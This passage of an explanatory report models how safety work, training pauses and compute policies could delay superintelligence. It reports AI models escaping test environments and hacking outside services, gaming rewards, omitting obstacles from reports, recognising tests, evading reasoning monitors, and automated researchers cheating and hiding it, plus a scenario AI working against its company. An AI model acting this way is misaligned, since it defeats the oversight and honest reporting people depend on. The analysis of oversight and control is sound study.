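Safety progress makes *t*(safe) earlier, and people use risk evaluation to determine whether that date has come. The safety requirement delays ASI only if there is enough restraint. Without that restraint, ASI arrives at *t*(possible), even if safety work is far behind.

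In a later essay on capability restraint, Carlsmith points out that a company slowing down alone can use up only its lead over competitors before it falls behind. In the illustrative case, if the leading company faces a five-year requirement but a rival six months behind ignores it, ASI arrives after 22 months. A model of several developers therefore has to calculate an ASI date for each and take the earliest.

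Carlsmith also thinks it misleading to picture restraint as a single pause in which researchers solve alignment once and for all. He prefers standards that apply again at each new level of capability. This can cause a delay even when the total amount of safety work is small. In the version of the illustrative takeoff where AI's contribution keeps doubling, the four orders of magnitude take 8.0, 4.8, 2.7 and 1.4 months. Suppose that each stage needs four months of safety work, which can begin only when the stage does. The takeoff then lasts:

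*8.0 + 4.8 + 4.0 + 4.0 = 20.8 months*

That is about four months longer than before. The safety work totals only 16 months, so it would have caused no delay if the company could have done all of it alongside the 17 months of capability research. The whole delay comes from the last two stages, because AI improves fastest then and safety work has less time to keep up.

The strictness of the standard matters too. Carlsmith warns against absolute standards, such as a formal proof of safety, because other dangers continue while people wait. On an idealised view, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned ASI by more than the background risk that safe ASI would remove. He discusses an analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that considers only people alive today and favours a slowdown of a few years at most. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and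 thinks a longer delay could be justified.

To see how much this choice affects the date, suppose the risk from ASI starts at 20% and halves with every two years of safety work.

| Background risk | Rate per year | Delay remains worthwhile for |
|---|---|---|
| Death of someone alive today, Bostrom's estimate | 2.5% | 3 years |
| Death of someone alive today, Carlsmith's estimate | 0.75% | 6 years |
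| Existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, Carlsmith's rough figure | 0.1% | 12 years |

Safety research progresses at the same speed in every row. A forecaster who knew exactly how fast alignment was improving would still need to predict the standard that people would apply.

### When better alignment speeds up research

An AI that misreports its results creates work for people, who have to find and repair the damage. METR's simplified model makes it possible to estimate how much time this could cost. METR assumes that if AI automates a share *f* of research tasks, research labour becomes *1/(1 − f)* times as productive. To allow for checking, let *q* be the human time spent checking AI's work, as a share of the time all the research would take without AI. The factor becomes:

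*1 / (1 − f + q)*

The next table shows the effect of checking when *q* is 10%. METR put the automated share between 25% and 50% in January 2026.

| Share of tasks automated | Gain without checking | Gain with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 9 times |

Checking has a small effect while people still do half of the work, but it becomes the main limit on research labour once AI does nearly everything else. Chan and colleagues expect automation to increase the need for review because AI can produce more experiments and code than people can, may make more errors, and sometimes exploits flaws in how a task is scored (reward hacking). Kwa's analysis of coding raises a similar issue. The value of extra code depends on whether it makes a researcher's other activities more or less valuable, and more AI-written code makes reliable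 checking more valuable.

Suppose AI automates 90% of the tasks and becomes so trustworthy that nobody has to check its work. Research labour becomes twice as productive, but experiment compute is still scarce. METR's exponent for labour is between about 0.1 and 0.35, so software progress speeds up by 7% to 27%. In the illustrative formula, *h* is then 1.07 to 1.27 and takeoff shortens by one to three months.

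Safety work can therefore make up some or all of the delay it causes. A company that gives safety half of its experiment compute makes up the four-month delay if *h* reaches 1/0.76, or about 1.32. With METR's highest exponent for labour, reaching that value would require research labour to become 2.2 times as productive. If safety takes 10% of the compute, *h* has to reach 1.04, which requires labour to become about 13% more productive.

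Some kinds of safety work are more likely than others to make up for the resources they use. Carlsmith distinguishes safety, meaning keeping control of an AI, from elicitation, meaning getting it to use its abilities in the ways people want. Better elicitation makes AI more useful day to day, while a test for hidden goals might prevent a disaster without speeding up experiments.

The uplift trend already includes some of this benefit, so *h* should differ from 1 only if trustworthiness will improve faster or slower than the trend implies.

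### When evidence of misalignment causes a slowdown

The signal formula describes a chain of events that can break at any link. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a leading AI is seriously misaligned, a 60% chance that people find out if it is, and a 40% chance that they respond with a one-year slowdown. The chance of a slowdown is:

*0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 12%*

There is a 12% chance of losing a year and an 88% chance of losing no time, which makes the expected delay about six weeks. The median date barely moves, so a forecaster who reported only the median would hide most of the effect.

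Better tests make a slowdown more likely even if AI is no more misaligned than before. Raising the chance of discovery from 60% to 90% raises the chance of a slowdown from 12% to 18%. An AI that is better at hiding its goals makes a slowdown less likely, so ASI could come sooner because nobody noticed that alignment had failed. False alarms could also cause delays, and a fuller model would add a term for them.

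The response depends partly on preparation. Carlsmith supports "building the brakes", or creating the ability to restrain development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. In the formula, this preparation raises the probability of a slowdown once such evidence appears, without requiring one now.

A no-slowdown forecast excludes the signal and any deliberate wait to meet a requirement. METR makes a similar exception when it predicts superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. The forecast can include the resources used for safety work and the benefit of trustworthy AI, at least while those resources remain modest.

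### Why alignment is harder to measure than compute

Anyone who knows how many chips a company used, what those chips can do and how long they ran can estimate the computation used in training. Alignment has no comparable unit. People have to infer it from behaviour, and an AI may behave differently when it recognises a test. Chan and colleagues think this could make safety research harder to speed up than capability research, because researchers cannot easily tell whether their changes have made AI safer or only better at concealing misbehaviour.

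They propose tracking oversight, which they define as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. "Oversight demand" is how much is needed, and "oversight capacity" is how much a company could provide with its staff, expertise and tools. A company may provide less than it could, to save time or money, so the gap depends on what it actually does:

*oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved*

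Automation can widen or narrow this gap. AI systems leave detailed logs, can be monitored continuously in ways people would not tolerate, and free researchers to spend more time on review. But a company might employ fewer researchers, and those who remain might lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. Faster progress also makes each decision matter more, since the next model could be a much larger advance than the last.

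The gap between the experiments a company runs and those it can review can grow even as its review capacity increases. Suppose reviewers can check every experiment. If AI then increases the number of experiments tenfold, and new tools let each reviewer check four times as many as before, the same reviewers can check only 40% of the experiments.

Chan and colleagues track changes in the need for oversight and don't try to set its absolute level, because people disagree about how to trade safety against cost and speed. A forecaster can therefore use their measures to see whether the gap is growing, but not to determine when it will be small enough. Several of the measures also have weaknesses that could make AI look safer than it is.

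| Measure | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment evaluations | Sabotage, deception and cheating in tests | AI may recognise the test and behave better |
| Trials of oversight | Share of deliberate sabotage that a company's monitoring catches | The AI acts on instructions, so the trial doesn't show whether it would attempt sabotage unprompted |
| Reviews of past work | Share of AI's output that contains defects | Reviewers may miss the kinds of errors that AI makes |
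| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | AI may avoid detection |

The number of recorded incidents can even rise when misalignment falls. If AI makes 100 attempts to undermine research in one year and the company detects 20% of them, it records 20 incidents. If AI makes 60 attempts the next year and better monitoring detects half, the company records 30. This 50% increase might prompt a slowdown even though AI made fewer attempts.

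Repeated testing creates a different problem. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes an approach called "bumpers", in which developers use several safeguards to catch misalignment and then try again. The post acknowledges that relying on the same tests many times creates selection pressure that undermines them. Suppose a training method always produces misaligned systems, and a test has an independent 90% chance of catching each one. After ten attempts, there is a 65% chance that at least one has passed. A developer that stopped at the first pass would wrongly conclude that *t*(safe) had arrived.

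### Does alignment have a single level?

If alignment had one measurable level, a forecaster could plot it over time, extend the line to the required standard and read off *t*(safe), much as forecasters use METR's time horizons to estimate a date for the Automated Coder. Carlsmith's diagrams include such a line, and he argues that they apply to whatever standard people choose, such as a maximum probability of failure. For one system in one setting, that probability would be a single number, but it would be hard to estimate.

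But Carlsmith intends the picture as a simplification, which he says omits, among other things, the many dimensions of capability and safety, the difference between developing and deploying an AI, and the range from minor misbehaviour to complete loss of control. He thinks the idea extends to many dimensions, where the aim is to avoid unsafe regions rather than stay below a line. A forecaster would then need to know the route development will take as well as its speed.

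An AI's safety also depends on its setting, so it can change even if the AI's goals stay the same. Carlsmith counts restricting an AI's options and strengthening the wider world's defences as safety progress. The same AI might be safe enough to run experiments under close monitoring but not to direct a company's research alone.

A single score would work reasonably well if the aspects of alignment improved together. Suppose six tests each catch half of all misaligned systems. If their errors are independent, only 1.6% of misaligned systems pass all six. If the tests all miss the same systems, half of all misaligned systems pass, and the last five tests add nothing. The average score is the same in both cases, but the remaining risk differs by a factor of 32.

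The formulas also depend on different facts about the same AI. Suppose an AI reports its results honestly and almost never cheats at coding, but would sabotage the training of a successor with different goals. It would speed up research, so *h* should be high, but it would fail a strict safety requirement, so *t*(safe) should be later. Averaging these facts into one score would give the wrong value for both *h* and *t*(safe).

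It is therefore better to estimate each input separately. The share of compute that goes to safety could come from a company's accounts, and *h* could be calculated as measured uplift minus the time spent on checking. The chance that evidence appears and leads to a slowdown is largely a matter of judgement. A forecaster can give only a wide range for *t*(safe). If the safety requirement is equally likely to take one, three, five or ten years, then with the same chips and algorithms, ASI arrives after 16 months in the first case and ten years in the last.

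## How much delay has safety work caused, and how much could it cause?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their AI training for safety reasons. The halts lasted days or weeks, and other research continued, so they probably delayed superintelligence by a few weeks at most. A delay of a year or more would require companies to hold back while rivals could overtake them, and companies have become less willing to promise that.

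### What stopped in 2026

The largest halts followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment. They hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (RL), the training stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that this pause lasted two weeks and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold.

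Anthropic's models had also gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models. It restarted them on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

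| Decision | What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause, announced in August | RL on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Some research, under stricter controls |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest RL run | One planned run | More than two weeks, until 28 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| Anthropic's summer pause | RL in higher-risk environments | Several weeks, and longer for some environments | RL in other environments |
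| OpenAI's September pause | RL and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Security tests in which AI agents tried to escape |
| OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | A public release | Nearly two months, until GPT-6.2 Astra | Work on the next version |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that the company had resumed the large run but was still holding back some smaller experiments. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported in August that neither company was stopping.

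### From days paused to days lost

A pause delays progress only to the extent that it stops progress:

*delay = length of pause × share of progress that stops*

OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses add up to 25 days. If the pauses halved the company's progress during that time, they set it back by about 12 days. OpenAI has not published how much they slowed its progress, though it said that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

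The hold on the largest run is harder to measure because OpenAI gave no starting date. It came after the July incident, so it lasted less than two months. Even if all of OpenAI's progress had depended on that run, the hold and the September pause together would have delayed the company by less than two and a half months. The actual delay was probably much smaller, because researchers could keep looking for better methods during the hold, and a run that starts late can use whatever they found. A delay at OpenAI also has less effect on the date of ASI if a competitor is close behind.

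Monitoring causes a smaller but permanent slowdown. OpenAI estimates that its new system for checking models' reasoning and actions adds about 20% to the computation it monitors. If a company ran this system on a fixed supply of chips, 83% of the supply would remain for the original work. If all experiments after AGI were monitored this way, about 93% of research effort would remain, and the illustrative 16-month takeoff would take one month longer. If the AI researchers themselves lost the same share of their chips, the delay could reach about two and a half months.

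In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after the model began gaming its rewards. In April, it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system that manages them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and took some researchers off training. Yet METR found that from October 2025 to October 2026, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before. That pace already includes the effects of the freeze and the pauses, so a forecaster who extends it into 2027 should add delay only for safety work beyond the 2026 level.

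Some of the April work may even have saved time. Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of its environments, including broken tasks and tasks that a model could pass by cheating. If these problems had been wasting, for example, 10% of its RL compute, fixing them would recover a month's worth of that compute within ten months.

Safety work may also have prevented longer pauses. To see what could happen without it, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic was testing its own safeguards, but the result suggests that neglecting safety can also cause delays, because similar incidents led to the summer's pauses.

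Repeated pauses could add up to a substantial delay. OpenAI's 25 days made up 27% of the three months from July to September. If a company spent the same share of the illustrative takeoff paused, and each pause stopped all progress, takeoff would last 22 months instead of 16. If progress continued at half speed during pauses, it would last 18.5 months. That quarter was exceptional, so these figures may be too high, but incidents could also become more frequent as AI gets better at escaping.

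### Delayed releases

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company wasn't satisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorisation or how it described its work to users. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited nearly two months, but the company's researchers did not have to stop working on better models.

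In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement on the company's own scale. OpenAI had also been using the model internally. So a forecaster who treated the cancelled release as a two-month delay to ASI would have counted time when OpenAI was getting better at automating its own research.

A delayed release can still affect research indirectly, because it reduces the revenue that pays for chips but also frees chips that would otherwise serve customers. Over two months, the freed chips could matter more than the lost revenue, so holding back a product could slightly speed up progress inside the company.

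A release during a pause can be just as misleading about the delay. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 soon after pausing its higher-risk training, but the LessWrong commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* argues that the model had probably finished training well before. If so, its release date is weak evidence of how much the pause slowed the next model.

The extra time did not obviously improve alignment either. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Zvi thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is falling behind, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and alignment to become harder over time. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders cannot tell how much worse it would have been.

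### Would companies wait longer?

The pauses of 2026 ended quickly partly because they had goals that engineers could meet. OpenAI isolated its systems from the internet, expanded its monitoring and repaired the flaws that its own agents found. Two outside reviewers, METR and the research group Redwood, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

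Meeting a requirement to show that a much stronger AI has safe goals could take far longer, and companies have become more careful about promising to wait. Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing increasingly dangerous AI, included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The old policy already allowed Anthropic to change its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

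The new policy relies more on publishing plans and results. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that when AI can automate research and development, Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in a public safety roadmap. Anthropic says missing these goals would reflect badly on it, but it doesn't treat them as hard commitments. It has also promised a risk report every three to six months. During a fast takeoff, AI could advance a long way between reports.

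Anthropic still paused some training that summer, so it was still willing to stop after removing the pledge. The change matters more for long delays. If it had a six-month lead, Anthropic might use part of it for safety work, but the new policy does not commit it to keep delaying once the lead is gone. OpenAI says it will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, but it decides for itself when safeguards are sufficient.

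Both companies say they would accept more delay if others did too. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown that would give the world an extra year or two. That is about 15 to 30 times as long as OpenAI's 25 days. If the extra time fell between AGI and ASI, the illustrative takeoff would last 28 to 40 months. Companies could add one year by slowing progress to 57% of the baseline speed, or two years by slowing it to 40%, without stopping work entirely.

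Competition makes it harder to act on such statements. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic was due to list its shares, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The record therefore gives reason to expect more pauses lasting weeks, but little reason to expect one company to delay by a year on its own.

### Can AI do the safety work?

If AI speeds up alignment research as much as it speeds up capability research, a demanding safety requirement might cause little delay. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether models that help build their successors could also help align them. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and cheating on tasks (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*).

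For each problem, AI agents first surveyed earlier research. Five AI researchers based on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program tested the model and posted its score, which the AI researchers used to choose what to try next. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions, and the program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

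The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

*share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)*

If training raised the share of cases in which a model was honest from 40% to 91%, the method closed 85% of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third therefore scored zero overall, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 60%. This made it harder for a method to succeed by exploiting the weaknesses of one test.

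The AI researchers made progress on all ten problems. For each one, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test the researchers had never seen. The methods selected for further checks still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced the problem in longer simulated conversations.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the AI researchers closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. Giving the AI researchers a human idea to start from did not improve their results. An AI researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips used for training, while the human researchers received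 $150 an hour.

The comparison favors the AI researchers because people had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing how well it worked. The winning AI method was also the best of about 150 attempts, so its score partly reflects luck. The main experiments used models with about two to seven billion parameters, far smaller than frontier systems. Chen and colleagues also ran week-long tests on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. They caught AI researchers cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, sometimes by concealing that they had broken a rule.

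The study's most important limit is that people had already identified the problems and built tests for them. When the AI researchers worked towards only one test, their improvements did not carry over to others. The study therefore shows that AI can make rapid progress where several good tests exist, but not how quickly it could design tests for problems nobody has yet observed.

### When the results are hard to check

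*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that this missing part is especially difficult to automate. In capability research, a benchmark usually shows whether a change has worked. Alignment researchers cannot safely put a powerful AI in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they have to judge how much they can learn from safer tests and whether the same mistake affects several results.

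Human judgement about such questions can be wrong in consistent ways. An AI trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Its errors may also differ from human errors, and copies of the same AI may all make them. More research would then produce more evidence without making the conclusion much more reliable. Zvi reports a related problem with GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did and could better evade monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

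In other fields, researchers can often correct a mistake after an experiment fails, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone found the error. The risk accumulates if each generation of AI helps assess the next. If each of five assessments independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 77%.

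The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest, since Chen and colleagues chose problems with existing tests partly because Bowkis and colleagues consider harder-to-check research more dangerous to automate. They disagree more about how much easy-to-check research can help with the rest. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that AI could do a great deal of experimental work on methods for checking AI, including ways to detect deception. Research with clear results might then make the other research easier to judge.

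For the date of ASI, the question is how much of the work needed to meet a safety requirement AI can speed up. Suppose the work would take five years without AI, and AI does a share *p* of it five times as fast:

*years needed = 5 × (1 − p + p/5)*

The next table compares this with the illustrative 16-month takeoff.

| Share of safety work that AI speeds up | Time to meet the requirement | Delay to ASI |
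|---|---|---|
| All | 12 months | None |
| 90% | 17 months | 1 month |
| 50% | 36 months | 20 months |
| None | 60 months | 44 months |

If AI could do half of the safety work instantly, the other half would still take 30 months and delay ASI by 14 months. The slow part of the work soon determines when ASI arrives, as it does in capability research.

These delays occur only if people recognise that the slow part is unfinished. If AI produces a convincing but false safety assessment after 12 months, the company meets its own requirement early and builds ASI after 16 months, with no delay. Forecasts of fast automated alignment and of undetected failure can therefore give the same date.

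### The two endings of AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, shows how a successful slowdown might change the dates. Its two endings begin with the same events. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to automate its research and, in September 2027, finds evidence that its best system, Agent-4, is misaligned. A Chinese rival is about two months behind.

In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which helps build a superintelligence that eventually kills humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain restricts communication between copies of Agent-4, confirms that Agent-4 is working against the company, and shuts the model down. OpenBrain returns to older models and trains new ones whose reasoning people can read. Outside experts join its safety team, and the US government gives it access to other companies' chips.

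| Milestone | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | August 2027 | August 2027 |
| ASI | December 2027 | April 2028 |

The decision to slow down delays ASI by about four months. The first two milestones come before the endings divide, so their dates are the same in both endings, and the time from the Superhuman AI Researcher to ASI doubles from four months to eight.

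The slowdown is short partly because OpenBrain gains extra chips and expert help, and partly because the scenario makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. The length of the safety work is also an assumption, so the four months are not an independent estimate. If the work had taken two years, OpenBrain's two-month lead over its rival would have run out long before the work was done, and the date of ASI would have depended on whether the rival also waited.

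## Which national policies would change the dates?

National policies delay superintelligence most when they reduce the compute that leading AI companies use for research. Rules about products or about other countries' chips affect the date of the first ASI much less, and policies that speed up construction bring it forward. The laws in force by late 2026 mostly require companies to report and manage risks, so they barely change the dates.

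The table uses the illustrative formula for takeoff, *T = D / (c + m × s)*, where *c* is growth in training compute, *s* is software progress without AI's help, and *m* is the factor by which AI speeds up that progress. The baseline is 16 months from AGI to ASI. Each row assumes that the policy applies throughout takeoff and that no rival reaches ASI first.

| Policy | Term it changes | Effect on a 16-month takeoff |
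|---|---|---|
| Limits on new data centres or power | Lower *c* and *s* | 7 months longer if compute growth halves, 22 if it stops |
| Chip export controls | Lower *c* and *s* in countries that lose chips | None for the leading American company |
| Cap on the size of training runs | *c* falls to zero | 3 months longer |
| Cap on compute for internal research | Lower *s* | 16 months longer if experiments lose 90% of their chips |
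| Minimum share of compute for customers | Lower *s* | Same as a research cap that frees as many chips |
| Ban on using the newest AI for research | Lower *m* | About 9 months longer if the AI must be nine months old |
| Audits | None | None on their own |
| Licence for each new system | Waiting time added to *T* | Up to 12 months longer with four three-month reviews |
| Mandatory pause | *c* and *s* fall to zero for a time | Longer by the length of the pause |
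| Delay before public release | None | Close to none |
| Faster permits or public investment in chips | Higher *c* and *s* | 6 months shorter if compute growth doubles |

### Data centres, power and training runs

A ban on new data centres would work slowly because companies would keep the ones they have. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), leading developers use only a minority of the world's AI compute, so they could keep growing for a while by taking a larger share. A company that normally triples its compute every year would get nearly eight months of its usual growth by doubling its share. The ban would slow research only once it limited the leading company's compute, and even then the company could move chips from serving customers to research.

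Limits on power at individual sites may also become less effective. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that companies will have less need for power-intensive data centres if they improve their products mainly by using more compute each time a model answers a user.

A cap on the size of training runs sets *c* to zero but leaves researchers free to improve the software, so takeoff lasts 19 months instead of 16. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that delaying only training runs creates a "software overhang", a stock of better methods that nobody has yet used in a large run. AI could improve suddenly when the government approves the next run, and in the meantime another country could steal the methods. Ord points out that companies can also use inference compute, the computation used to run a model, as part of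 a more complex training programme, so a cap that counted only the initial training run would miss some of the training.

Faster permits would bring AGI forward. If a new law cut six months from every construction project, the leading company would have at any date the chips it would otherwise have had six months later. AGI could then arrive at most six months sooner, and probably a little less, because the company's human staff wouldn't grow any faster. A permit granted after AGI would make little difference to a 16-month takeoff if the data centre takes two years to build. Public investment in chips would have the same effect as faster permits if the leading company couldn't have raised the money itself. Public money for safety research would bring ASI forward only if an unmet safety requirement was holding it back.

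### Cutting the compute for research

A government could instead limit how much compute a company uses for research. If experiments lose 90% of their chips, research effort falls by a factor of 2.5, on the AI Futures Project's estimate, and takeoff lasts:

*T = 4 / (0.5 + 5 × 0.5 / 2.5) = 4 / 1.5 ≈ 2.67 years*

This is twice the baseline of 1.33 years. If training compute also stops growing, *c* is zero and:

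*T = 4 / (0 + 5 × 0.5 / 2.5) = 4 years*

Both figures assume that the AI researchers keep all their chips. If they also lose 90% of them, research effort in METR's model falls to 10% to 15% of its original level, and takeoff lasts 4.5 to 5.3 years even while training compute keeps growing. A law that capped compute for experiments but not for the AIs running them would therefore have much less effect than one that capped both.

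In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for the American government:

- A temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. One way to enforce it is to make companies spend all their compute on outside customers.
- Minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research.
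- A rule that companies may use AI for AI research only if its training ended some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- A maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would estimate for each company.

The project would introduce these policies roughly in this order, simplest first, but would adopt either the compute shares or the nine-month rule, not both. The pause is a stopgap. During it, people could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently, and companies might generate training data in advance to use when it ends.

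The minimum shares leave 5% of compute for capability research. Companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions, to discourage them from passing off capability work as safety work. A company that used its safety compute to improve capabilities would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. However, a company might also keep its best methods out of experiments it has to publish, which would make the safety research less useful. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a safety share of about 5% and raising it as auditors learn what works. In its modelling, it assumes that using 25% of compute for safety would advance capabilities as much as using another 5% for capability research, so the effective share for capability research is 10%.

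In November, Larsen and Dean (2026) developed the idea further for the same organisation in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Their example company starts with about 66% of its compute contributing to capabilities and 19% serving customers. They estimate that capping the capabilities share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They don't expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to prepare a more durable policy.

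The illustrative formula gives a similar answer. A cut from 66% to 15% that affects only experiments leaves 55% of research effort and lengthens takeoff by ten months from the baseline, to about 26 months. A cut to 10% adds 13 months to the baseline. If the AI researchers lose chips in the same proportion as the experiments, the 15% cap adds at least 22 months. Larsen and Dean's estimate is near the low end of this range, which is plausible because their year comes before AI does most of the research. Both calculations rest on the same organisation's work, so their agreement is weak evidence.

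Companies would lose less revenue from this than from a shutdown. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, so companies could probably use the chips taken from research to serve paying customers.

A percentage cap loses its effect as the company grows. If total compute triples every year, 15% of the new total will equal 66% of the original total after 16 months, and the company can then run as many experiments as it did before the cap. The cap sets research compute back by 16 months, and growth then continues at the old rate. A cap on the absolute amount of research compute would limit it for as long as the cap lasted.

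*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a post by felipecalerof on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes an absolute cap of this kind. Companies below the cap would pay a tax on research compute that rises with the amount they use. A separate limit on individual training runs would catch companies that evaded the other two rules. Regulators could adjust all three as evidence came in.

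### Which part of takeoff gets longer

Most of the extra time from the AI Futures Project's own compute shares comes early, which the group considers a weakness. It would rather have that time late in takeoff, when the risks are higher and more capable AIs could help with safety research. The nine-month rule is better in this respect because old models fall further behind the newest ones as progress speeds up.

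The difference shows in the version of the illustrative takeoff where *m* starts at 2 and doubles after each order of magnitude. The calculation for the nine-month rule assumes that the models a company may use at the start also double the pace of software progress.

| Part of the distance to ASI | No policy | 90% less experiment compute | Only AI at least nine months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order of magnitude | 8.0 months | 13.3 months | 8.0 months |
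| Second | 4.8 months | 9.2 months | 8.0 months |
| Third | 2.7 months | 5.7 months | 5.2 months |
| Fourth | 1.4 months | 3.2 months | 4.4 months |
| Total | 17 months | 32 months | 26 months |

The compute cut adds more time overall, but over a third of that time falls in the first stage. The nine-month rule doesn't slow the first stage and triples the length of the last. It would also do little if AI didn't speed up research much, so people who doubt a fast takeoff have less reason to oppose it. One reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that it would be hard to define when training ends, since companies keep modifying their models, and that capabilities would build up without real-world evidence about alignment.

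The limit on risk would directly cap the chance of an AI takeover. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation reduces this to about 40% while the US stays ahead of China. It calculates that each of three frontier companies could be allowed roughly 1% risk a month. If the risks are independent, the total would be 42% over 18 months, the time it assumes for a full-speed advance from the Automated Coder to TED-AI. Over 30 months, the total would be 60% under the same limit. Regulators would have to tighten the monthly limit as takeoff got longer, or the delay would cancel the benefit.

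Unlike a compute cap, such a limit would reward a company for using a safer but slower method, or for withdrawing a model that misbehaved. But nobody can measure these risks precisely. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use a subjective assessment to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project regards this option as the best in principle and the hardest to run well.

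felipecalerof also wants to spend more time at particular levels of capability, the "critical windows" in which efforts to reduce risk achieve most, and argues that common proposals are poorly suited to this. A six-month pause adds time at whatever level AI has reached when the pause begins. In the table's first column, a pause at the start of takeoff adds six months there and none to the last two stages, which still take about four months together. Halving the pace during those last two stages would add only four months in total, but it would double the time available when AI is most capable.

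The objection to token taxes, which charge for each piece of text a model processes, is that a policy should act where the risk arises. An intelligence explosion would come from research inside companies, and taxing customers' use could leave more chips for researchers. felipecalerof supports a tax on the use of powerful systems, but to slow job losses. A moratorium on data centres is too blunt by the same standard, because it restricts hospitals and software companies that use existing models as well as the research that makes new ones.

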